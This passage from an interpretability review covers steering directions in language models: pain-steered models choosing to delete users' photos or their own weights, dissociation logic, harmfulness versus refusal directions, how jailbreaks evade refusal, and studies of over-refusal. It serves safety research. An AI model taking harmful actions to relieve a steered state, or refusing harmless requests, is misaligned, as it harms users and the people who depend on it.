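Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (*The Pain Axis*, 2026) extracted a direction for pain by contrasting painful situations with fear, other negative emotions and neutral content. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop automatically denying that it has feelings, then steered it along this direction and asked it to choose between two buttons.

In one test of relief-seeking, the model could press a button described as relieving its pain, sometimes with a harmful consequence for the user or another model. In one version, pressing the button switched the steering off, and in the other it did nothing. After pressing a harmful button, the model pressed it again 58 percentage points more often when the steering stayed on than when it switched off. The gap was 52 points with random directions, so it mostly reflects whether steering is on rather than an attempt to end the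 pain. When relief had no downside and the alternative did nothing, the pain-steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering.

The harmful choices were more specific. These are the shares of first choices that selected the harmful option, without any promise of relief:

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
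| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

Tagliabue and colleagues tried another 100 random directions on these four choices, and at most five matched the pain direction on any one choice. On five other harmful buttons, which also promised relief, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded the pain direction's average. How specific the effect is to the pain direction therefore depends on the behaviour, even within the same model.

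Sadness was the most useful control. Its effect looked like a weaker version of pain's when the alternative was an inert switch, but when the alternative was turning on a lamp, the model chose the harmful option far more often when steered with pain than with sadness. Some similarity is expected, because the sadness and pain directions had an average cosine of 0.38 across 25 models.

The directions had equal lengths rather than equal divergence on neutral text, so they may not have disturbed the model equally. Accuracy on factual questions was about 69% whether the model was steered along the pain direction, steered along random directions or not steered, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But when Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button was better and which was worse, the pain-steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering along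 the pain direction may therefore make the model name the harmful button whatever the question is.

The effects also depended on steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those made without steering, and at 1.5 times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

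## When does a double dissociation in behaviour show two constructs?

When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B, the model mentioned hints much more often but followed them only slightly more often. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation, and they have argued for decades about what dissociations in brain-damaged patients show about the mind. Much of that argument also applies to directions in a language model.

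### Single, double and crossover dissociations

A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite patterns show a double dissociation. Hans-Lukas Teuber described the inference from double dissociations in 1955, and Tim Shallice examined it at length in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic case of two patients with reading problems. KT could read all regular and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists concluded that people read by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules. On this account, brain damage spared the rule route in KT and the whole-word route in WB.

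A single dissociation is much weaker evidence. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Both activities depend on the knee, but running strains it more. Suppose a model hedges whenever its caution score is above 1 and refuses whenever the score is above 3. Pushing the score from 0 to 2 makes the model hedge but not refuse, even though both behaviours depend on the same score. Nguyen and colleagues' result could have a similar explanation if changing whether the model follows a hint takes a larger push.

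Some double dissociations are also weak. Suppose patient A scores 90% on naming and 70% on spelling, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. Each does better on a different task, but A scores higher than B on both. A may have less damage to a single resource, with naming declining faster than spelling as damage increases. In a crossover dissociation, each patient does better than the other on one task. KT was better than WB at made-up words, and WB was probably better than KT at irregular ones.

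### From a crossover to two constructs

Suppose r is a refusal direction and c is a direction for hedging, meaning answers full of "perhaps" and "I'm not certain". The argument that refusal and hedging are different constructs might go like this:

1. Steering along r produces more refusal than steering along c, and steering along c produces more hedging than steering along r.
2. This could not happen if both behaviours depended on a single variable.
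3. So they depend on at least two variables.
4. Each variable belongs to its own mechanism, one for refusal and one for hedging.
5. The two mechanisms correspond to two constructs.

Step 2 does not always hold. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in 1988 that a single process can produce dissociations, even crossovers. This can happen when one behaviour rises with the hidden variable while the other falls. For example, if a more assertive model refuses more and hedges less, any two levels of assertiveness will produce a crossover.

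Step 2 also assumes that an intervention shifts the variable equally for both behaviours, but ablation often doesn't. In the example of the bomb recipe and the footballer's birthday, ablating the refusal direction made the model answer only the bomb request, and ablating the confidence direction made it answer only the footballer request. This is a perfect double dissociation between refusing and abstaining, but the model has only one decision variable. The dissociation appears because ablation removes a different amount from each prompt's score.

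### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber proposed a way to test the single-variable account in 1979, called state-trace analysis. It plots each experimental condition as a point, with one behaviour on each axis. Suppose both behaviours rise with a hidden variable u:

refusal = f(u)

hedging = g(u)

If refusal is higher in one condition than in another, u must be higher too, so hedging can't be lower. All the points therefore lie on one rising curve. Its shape doesn't matter, and nobody has to measure u.

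The table shows invented results for two steering directions at three strengths. Refusal is the percentage of borderline requests that the model refuses, and hedging is the percentage of factual questions that it answers with a hedge. The refusal rates are the same in both scenarios.

| Steering | Refusal | Hedging, if one variable controls both | Hedging, if one variable can't explain both |
|---|---|---|---|
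| None | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| c, strength 1 | 7% | 35% | 35% |
| c, strength 2 | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| c, strength 3 | 20% | 58% | 58% |
| r, strength 1 | 16% | 55% | 25% |
| r, strength 2 | 40% | 62% | 30% |
| r, strength 3 | 85% | 66% | 38% |

In the one-variable scenario, c at full strength raises hedging by 38 points and refusal by 15, while r raises hedging by 46 and refusal by 80. Sorting the seven conditions by refusal also sorts them by hedging, so they all lie on one curve. The direction r may just push the same variable further than c does, to levels where hedging has nearly stopped rising and refusal is rising quickly. The different effects are therefore not enough to call c a hedging direction and r a refusal direction.

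In the other scenario, hedging is higher with c at strength 3 than with r at strength 2 (58% against 30%), but refusal is lower (20% against 40%). If both behaviours rose with a single variable u, u would have to be both higher and lower with c than with r. This rules out such a variable, even though each direction changes both behaviours and the two strengths differ.

Both differences have to be real, though. With 200 prompts per test, they are 5.9 and 4.5 standard errors from zero, but with 20 prompts per test they are only 1.9 and 1.4, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

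Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion, reversed association, for cases where one behaviour falls as u rises. It requires the two behaviours to move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The invented data meet this criterion. Refusal and hedging both rise between no steering and c at strength 3, but between c at strength 3 and r at strength 2, refusal rises and hedging falls. No curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all three points.

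Hedging might also rise and then fall as u increases, because a sufficiently cautious model refuses instead of giving a hedged answer. But sorted by refusal, the hedging rates are 20, 35, 50, 25, 58, 30 and 38%, which rise and fall more than once. The experiment couldn't have ruled out this explanation with only one strength per direction.

### Plaut's network

Two behaviours can depend on two variables without each having its own mechanism. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, gives an example using a network that Plaut and Shallice (1993) built in *Deep dyslexia* to model a reading disorder.

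The network maps the letters of a word to its meaning, and then the meaning to a pronunciation. Its vocabulary is 20 pairs of words, each made up of a concrete word and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". A meaning is a pattern over 98 features, such as having legs or relating to money. Concrete words have 18.2 features on average and abstract words have 4.7.

A direct pathway leads from letters to meaning through 10 intermediate units. Another 10 "clean-up" units receive the meaning and send signals back, which pulls a slightly wrong pattern towards the correct one. Plaut and Shallice removed a random share of the connections in one place at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times:

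| Lesion | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

This crossover resembles the reading scores of two real patients. PW could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36% and 55%.

Plaut and Shallice attribute the result to concrete words having more features than abstract words. Concrete words therefore activate the clean-up units strongly, which helps the network read them when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words get little help from clean-up, so they suffer less without it. The network read abstract words better than concrete ones only after severe clean-up lesions, and moderate lesions produced no clear difference between the two.

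State-trace analysis works well on these results. The direct pathway has two sets of connections, and Plaut and Shallice tested nine levels of damage to each. Ranking the 18 conditions by accuracy on concrete words gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on abstract words, apart from two reversals of at most 0.4 percentage points. Plotting one accuracy against the other therefore puts the conditions close to a single curve, and damage to either set has nearly the same effect as some amount of damage to the other. The severe clean-up lesions are far from this curve, so accuracy depends on at least two variables.

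But the network uses both pathways for every word, so it would be wrong to infer that it has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about what to call a module, since the two lesions affect different parts of the network. That seems fair, but those parts still don't correspond to the two kinds of word. For refusal and hedging, we are asking whether there is such a correspondence.

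Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network without intermediate or clean-up units. They made 100 copies at each level of damage. Removing connections between letters and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level it hurt concrete words more in some copies. When removing connections within the meaning layer hurt one type of word disproportionately, it was always concrete words.

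Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as impaired in one direction or the other however small the difference. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route are just the tails of a bell curve. A researcher who tries 100 steering combinations of layer, strength and prompt, then reports the two most opposite results, may likewise find a double dissociation in noise. Choosing the combinations on half the prompts and testing them on the other half would guard against this.

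Chance crossovers are more common in small networks, where a single unit can act as a module. Bullinaria and the psychologist Nick Chater found in 1995 that apparent double dissociations disappeared as they made their networks larger. Bullinaria later produced a crossover in a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, but only when irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones in training, and only when comparing particular amounts of damage to units and connections. Crossovers are therefore possible without separate modules, but they seem hard to produce by accident in large networks, so a crossover is still some evidence for separate modules.

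### Rotating and stretching activations

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, report a crossover in Pythia-410M, a small language model. At layers 8 to 15, they either rotated each activation in a random direction, keeping its length, or changed its length and kept its direction. Both changes moved the activation by the same distance. A distance of 5 is roughly 20 to 30% of an activation's usual length.

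They measured the model's prediction loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences and tested its grammar with 200 pairs of sentences like "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, which it did 89.5% of the time before any change.

| Change to the activations | Distance | Increase in loss | Drop in grammar accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
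| Stretch or shrink | 5 | 0.70 | 20.4 |
| Stretch or shrink | 10 | 3.26 | 33.5 |
| Rotate | 5 | 3.76 | 1.6 |
| Rotate | 10 | 7.06 | 12.4 |

The crossover doesn't depend on the matched distances that Vardhan and Teja emphasise. Changing the length by 5 harms grammar more than rotating by 10 does, but harms prediction much less. If the measurements are sound, no single amount of damage can explain both results.

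However, the grammar test may not be sound. It compares the probabilities of two sentences, so it misses any damage that lowers both equally. Loss rose by 3.76, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 43 on average, yet grammar accuracy hardly changed.

The changes in length could have the opposite problem, because Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to stretch or shrink. Suppose the log-probability is −40 for the grammatical sentence and −41 for the ungrammatical one, and that shrinking lowers either score by 3 while stretching lowers it by 1. If both sentences get the same change, the grammatical one still scores higher. But if the grammatical sentence shrinks and the other stretches, their scores become −43 and −42, and the model gets the pair wrong even though it has lost no knowledge of grammar. Vardhan and Teja don't specify whether both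 sentences in a pair got the same change. Random rotations in 1,024 dimensions would cause less of this problem, because they probably all do about the same amount of damage.

A second crossover in the paper does not depend on the grammar test. Restoring the original attention outputs recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2% of the loss caused by changes in length. Restoring the outputs of the normalisation steps, which rescale activations inside each layer, recovered 13.7% of the rotation loss and 29.9% of the length loss. This suggests that the two kinds of damage spread partly by different routes in this model.

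Neither result generalises well. Vardhan and Teja report grammar accuracy only for Pythia-410M. In OPT-1.3B, restoring attention helped more after changes in length than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, small changes in length increased the loss about five times as much as rotations did, the opposite of the result in Pythia.

### Looking for two routes in a word-repetition network

Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, looked for a double dissociation and found only a single one. They trained a recurrent network on the sounds of 30,000 English words until it could repeat all of them, and it also repeated 97.25% of a set of made-up words. Psychologists have proposed that people repeat familiar words from memory and new words by rules, so Dager and colleagues tested whether the network had developed both routes.

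Removing one unit at a time gave 128 damaged networks. Every one made about as many errors on real words as on made-up words, or somewhat fewer on real words. If there were separate routes, some removals might have affected mainly real words and others mainly made-up ones. One removal caused errors on up to 80% of both kinds, because the network stopped before the end of the word.

A single resource would explain this pattern if made-up words are harder, and even the undamaged network made its few errors on them. But Dager and colleagues note that the lack of a double dissociation doesn't show there is only one route. If each route is spread over many units, removing one unit may hardly affect either route.

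Larger lesions can produce different kinds of error depending on which part of the model is damaged. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five language models with about 1 billion parameters and checked the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after damage to attention and 59.4% after damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Damage to attention disproportionately affected fluency and word sounds, while feed-forward damage more often produced vague or off-topic text.

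The difference remained when Roll and colleagues matched the lesions for overall number of symptoms, so it doesn't just reflect how much damage each lesion did. But it was small. The rate of unclear meaning after feed-forward damage, for example, was only 2.2 percentage points above the average for all lesions. And as in Plaut's network, different symptoms after different lesions don't imply separate modules, so the result doesn't show that attention is a fluency module.

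### Separable effects

Two directions can have separable effects on two behaviours that belong to one construct. For example, one direction could affect only curt refusals and another only apologetic refusals. A researcher therefore needs independent reasons to think that the two behaviours measure different constructs.

The extra variable may also have little to do with either construct. If steering along r garbles some answers, the model will seem to hedge less, and that alone may move the points off the curve. This is one reason to compare r with control directions that disturb the model just as much.

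Conversely, two constructs can differ without producing a double dissociation. If refusal depends on recognising harm, steering along the harmfulness direction will change both recognition and refusal, while steering along the refusal direction may change only refusal. Telling the two constructs apart then requires another kind of test, such as asking a question to which a model that recognises harm should answer "yes".

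If r and c produce a crossover at several strengths, and it recurs on new prompts with coherent replies, a researcher can conclude that the two directions have separable effects on refusal and hedging in this model and on these tasks. Other models would need further experiments, because an effect can reverse from one model to another, as it did between Pythia and TinyLlama.

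## Are harmfulness and refusal separate in language models?

When a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it has usually also detected that the request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found their refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could track either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a crossed design to separate the two.

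### Four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues collected harmful and harmless prompts, including some of each kind that a model refused and some that it answered. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. Fixed template tokens between these two positions mark the end of the user's turn. Refusals of harmful prompts depended heavily on these template tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form there.

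At each of the two positions, they computed the average activation for refused harmful prompts and for answered harmless prompts. They then checked which average the other two groups were closer to:

| Group | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Refused harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless, refused | Answered harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

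So activations at the end of the instruction group by harmfulness, and activations at the end of the prompt group by refusal.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that activations at the end of the prompt might also group by how harmful the model judges the prompt to be. If a model mistook a harmful prompt for a harmless one, it would answer, and its activations would look like those for harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on steering for stronger evidence.

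### "Could this user prompt cause harm?"

The harmfulness direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction, while the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. But adding either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so steering on ordinary prompts doesn't distinguish the two directions.

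Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" test that does. After the user's instruction, they added a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. These are the typical answers:

| Instruction | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
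| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

Adding the refusal direction on the bomb prompt pushes the answer away from "Certainly". If both directions only made the model represent requests as more harmful, adding either one would push the answer towards "Certainly". The two directions therefore have different effects, whatever the angle between them.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. This is less certain, because "No" in their test is both the verdict that a prompt is harmless and a word that often begins a refusal. In an online discussion of the paper, one author confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers, and suggested that the refusal direction works shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens.

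If so, the push towards "No" may override the model's judgement, and the answer can't show whether that judgement changed. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make the test more informative. Kazei's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B raised a similar problem, because steering produced the opening words of a refusal more often than an actual refusal.

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is better. Steering along it makes the model answer "Certainly" in one task and refuse to help with a cake in the other. A push towards either refusal words or "Certainly" wouldn't explain both results. The direction seems to change something that both tasks depend on, although this could be broader than harm, such as how sensitive a topic is.

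A model can also represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it, even when no steering is applied. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless from the model's activations at the end of the instruction. With Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that flags unsafe prompts. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions.

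### Directions from different positions

The cosine of 0.1 between the two directions is much weaker evidence than the steering, because the whole angle comes from the difference in token position. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, but at different tokens. At the same token, the two methods would give the same vector, with a cosine of 1.

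*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a reason to expect a large angle between a direction taken within the request and one taken at the template token where the model is about to reply. In four models, activations at that token had an effective dimension of only 9 to 15. Within the request, it was above 33 in the three models with reported values. Directions for the content of a request and for the decision about it may therefore be nearly perpendicular just because activations vary differently at the two positions. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that even exactly perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers.

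*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that directions from the end of the instruction outperformed those from the end of the prompt in most settings, and that harmfulness and refusal-related directions had weak cosine similarity. It calls the two representations "partially distinct".

If only position mattered, directions for a single construct would also change between positions. Chua and colleagues tested this by extracting two more directions from the first 32 tokens of replies:

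harmfulness in the reply = mean on harmful replies − mean on harmless replies

refusal in the reply = mean on refusals − mean on harmful replies

At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, each construct's prompt and reply directions were aligned, while directions for different constructs were nearly perpendicular. This supports two constructs. But Qwen2.5-7B gave a different pattern:

| Directions compared in Qwen2.5-7B | Cosine at layer 12 | Cosine at layer 27 |
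|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

By Campbell and Fiske's standards, two measures of the same construct should ideally agree more than measures of different constructs that share a method. In Qwen, measures of the same construct taken at different positions agree less than measures of different constructs taken at the same position, so position affects agreement more than the construct does.

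The cosine of 0.69 is even more surprising given how the two reply directions are computed. The mean activation for harmful replies is added in one and subtracted in the other, so three unrelated means, equally far apart, would give a cosine of −0.5. In Qwen, the average activation instead moves in similar directions from harmless to harmful replies and from harmful replies to refusals.

### Refusals of harmless requests

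A fairer comparison would use all four groups of prompts at one token. In an appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-9B, at a template token just before the reply:

| One direction | The other direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Refused harmless − answered harmless | 0.10 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Refused harmful − answered harmful | 0.47 |
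| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refused harmless − answered harmless | 0.28 |

The usual refusal direction separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. It has little in common with the direction that separates refused harmless prompts from answered harmless ones. Noise can't explain the difference, because repeated estimates of the same direction had cosines of 0.77 or more with each other. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and isn't a general refusal axis.

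This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the end of the prompt group by refusal. Measure both differences from the mean for answered harmless prompts, and let m lead to refused harmful prompts and b to refused harmless prompts. The refused harmless prompts are closer on average to the refused harmful ones only if

b · m > |m|²/2

With a cosine of 0.10, b would have to be more than five times as long as m, which seems unlikely.

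Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". At layer 17, the over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. The refused harmless prompts would be closer to the harmful ones only if b were at least 1.2 times as long as m. But the over-refusal directions were noticeably short, and the refused prompts stayed within the clusters for their tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis.

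The studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used straightforward instructions, whereas Maskey and colleagues often put sensitive text inside a task with a fixed template.

Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal varies by task and occupies a higher-dimensional subspace than harmful refusal. They found that over-refusal directions differed between tasks, and that activations on over-refused prompts needed more principal components to reach 80% of the variance than those for harmful refusal. The component count is weak evidence, because mixing several tasks would raise it anyway. Translation and sentiment prompts, for example, differ from each other whether or not the model refuses them.

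A probe separated over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have detected differences in wording between the datasets. Their interventions are better evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ, because removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced harmful refusals more than over-refusals.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

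Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 categories, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones for each category. Six categories concern safety or content policy, and one covers over-refusal. The other four cover requests that exceed the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as human, incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer.

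In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they varied a lot:

| Categories compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes, hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported requests, indeterminate questions | 0.80 |
| Help with crimes, unsupported requests | 0.48 |
| Help with crimes, incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| Over-refusal, incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Directions from separate samples of one category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so the categories differ by much more than sampling noise.

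The typical cosine is around 0.5, but ten of the 11 directions share a pool of harmless prompts. As with the shared neutral prompts discussed earlier, this alone can produce a cosine of 0.5. It does so if the two categories' means and the harmless mean are unrelated and equally far apart. The very high and very low cosines are therefore better evidence than the typical ones.

The source of the prompts may also affect how similar the directions are. All four non-safety categories come from the CoCoNot dataset. A safety direction from CoCoNot had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions for those categories, while one from another dataset, WildGuardMix, had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31. Both safety directions are supposed to track the same kind of refusal. But the directions did not cluster purely by dataset, since CoCoNot's safety direction grouped with the other safety directions.

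Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions reflect topics. Every category covered many topics, and most topics appeared in many categories. They then rewrote the prompts behind some of the directions to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal. One new direction came from safety prompts rewritten as capability requests. Steering Gemma along it raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the count by at most seven, so most of them provide little evidence either way.

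Harmfulness may not be a single construct. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions for subcategories of harm share some structure but don't converge on one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did.

### Why steering and ablation disagree

Joad and colleagues report that steering along any of the 11 directions gives nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. But at the steering strength they used for their main results in Gemma, the model refused 92 to 100% of harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. This measure can't distinguish between directions that all make a model refuse almost everything.

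Their results at lower strengths are more useful. Each cell shows the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless ones:

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95%, 22% | 98%, 66% | 100%, 100% |
| Professional advice | 94%, 29% | 98%, 82% | 100%, 100% |
| Unsupported requests | 89%, 22% | 91%, 38% | 95%, 69% |
| Incomplete requests | 94%, 20% | 92%, 38% | 94%, 47% |

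The two directions have very different effects at equal strength, but the crime direction at strength 30 gives about the same pair of rates as the unsupported-request direction at strength 60. The directions may therefore change the same variable by different amounts, which is the possibility that state-trace analysis tests. The model refused nearly all the harmful prompts throughout, so these data were very unlikely to reveal a second variable.

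The two directions may differ more in Llama-3-8B. When the model refused 30% of harmless prompts, it refused 60% of harmful ones with the direction for inappropriate topics and 46% with the direction for incomplete requests. With 100 prompts of each kind, this 14-point gap is only about two standard errors.

A second variable does appear in the reasons the model gives for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests made every refusal cite the model's limitations, while steering along three of the safety directions made every refusal cite safety or ethics. In Llama, the reasons were more mixed.

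Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Gemma originally refused every prompt. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, it still refused 34 to 45% of the requests in the four non-safety categories, but at most 15% in the other categories. They report similar rates of roughly 30 to 50% for Llama and Qwen after ablation, although the rates for incomplete requests were only 11% and 15%. They chose prompts that Gemma had refused, so the figures for the other two models have no proper baseline.

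Steering and ablation can give conflicting results like these if several inputs contribute to one decision, as in the earlier example of the bomb recipe and the footballer's birthday. Here the inputs could be safety concerns, missing abilities and missing information. Raising any of them enough would make the model refuse even a cake recipe, so steering suggests a single mechanism. But the mechanisms look separate under ablation, because removing the safety input would affect only the refusals that depend on it.

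Both accounts are right about part of the model. Steering shows that the inputs lead to the same decision, and ablation shows which input a particular refusal depends on. These count as one construct if "refusal" means the decision, and as three if it means the reason for the decision.

The ablation results also depend heavily on the estimate of the direction. In Gemma, ablating one direction derived from WildGuardMix safety prompts reversed 2% of refusals, while ablating another reversed 76%. A refusal that persists after ablating one safety direction may therefore still depend on safety concerns.

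Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the categories share. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each one fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, then kept the top 1,000. They report that between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists.

That can't be right, because the overlap of all 11 lists can't exceed the overlap of any two, and some pairs in the same layers share only 731 to 787 features. That is still far more than the 61 or so that two random lists would share. However, if fewer than 1,000 features fired differently on the two kinds of prompt, ties could have filled the rest of each list with the same irrelevant features. Lists from unrelated contrasts, such as cooking and sport, would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal.

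The shared features don't have a consistent meaning, either. Given examples from the crime category, a language model labelled one of them as requests for malware and private information. Given examples of unsupported requests, it labelled the same feature as requests to translate or transcribe attached media. The feature may respond to something more general, such as requests that a model should decline.

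### How training changes the relationship

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, they might develop at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The study looked at the refusal direction and at a three-dimensional subspace for moral content, which is broader than harmfulness.

The moral subspace took shape during pretraining, when the model learned to predict text. Its cosine similarity to its form at the end of pretraining was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and later rose to 0.999. Fine-tuning on example conversations then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training hardly changed it.

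Most of the refusal direction developed after pretraining. The same contrast in the pretrained model gave a direction with a cosine of only 0.155 to the final one. This low similarity isn't just noise, because both directions had a split-half agreement of 0.99. But a covariance-matched null rarely exceeded 0.07, so the pretrained model already had a weak precursor of refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson also found a cosine of 0.10 between OLMo's refusal and moral judgement directions, both at the token where the reply begins, and interpreted this as active separation. But activations at this token have so few effective dimensions that about a third of random pairs of directions would be at least as close to perpendicular.

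An intervention gives stronger evidence. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the activation from one request into the other. Copying more of the moral subspace changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of the causal input to refusal came from outside the moral subspace. These results fit the view that recognising harm contributes to refusal but is not the same thing. In Llama, however, refusal depended on broader moral content, so the relationship may differ between models.

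Training can also bring harmfulness and refusal closer together. HARC, the fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues developed, aims to make the model activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Let h be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, let q be the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction, and let k be a target value. The coupling penalties for a prompt are

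harmful prompt: max(0, k − h) + max(0, k − q)

harmless prompt: max(0, h) + max(0, q)

The method applies similar penalties to replies. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

Before this training, the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and much less similar in the late layers. Afterwards, their cosine similarity was higher in the trained layers (25 to 28) and the layers after them, while earlier layers changed little. Qwen showed the same pattern around its own trained layers. The angle between the two directions therefore depends partly on training, and it can change even when the meanings of "harmful" and "refusal" stay the same.

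The higher cosine has the same problem as the original low one, because the two directions still come from different tokens and share their labels. Jailbreak prompts give better evidence that the relationship changed. In the original Llama, successful role-play jailbreaks scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, while successful jailbreaks that reworded the request did the opposite. After the training, both kinds scored high on both directions, like ordinary harmful requests.

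The reworded requests scored high on the original refusal direction even though the model answered them. Either a later step overrode the decision to refuse, or the direction measured something other than refusal.

HARC training also reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak in Llama from 43% to 9%, compared with 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. On one test of over-refusal, HARC reduced the rate from 11% to 4%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 24%. The coupling therefore seems to do more than give the model extra practice at refusing. It helped least with harmful requests disguised as code, which scored low on both directions before the training and stayed close to harmless prompts after it.

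## Are truth, honesty and confidence separate in language models?

Truth, honesty and confidence can all be properties of the same sentence, so a probe called a truth probe or a lie detector may track any of them, or something that usually accompanies them. Harmfulness and refusal are easier to locate, because harmfulness is a property of a request and refusal is a property of a reply.

### Four properties of one sentence

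Suppose a model asserts a sentence, and let b be the probability that the model itself gives the sentence of being true. Four properties are easy to confuse:

1. Truth: the sentence is true.
2. Represented truth: the model represents the sentence as true, so b is above 0.5.
3. Honesty: the model represents what it asserts as true.
4. Confidence: the model is sure whether the sentence is true, so b is far from 0.5 in either direction.

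| Case | True? | Represented as true? | Honest? | Sure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
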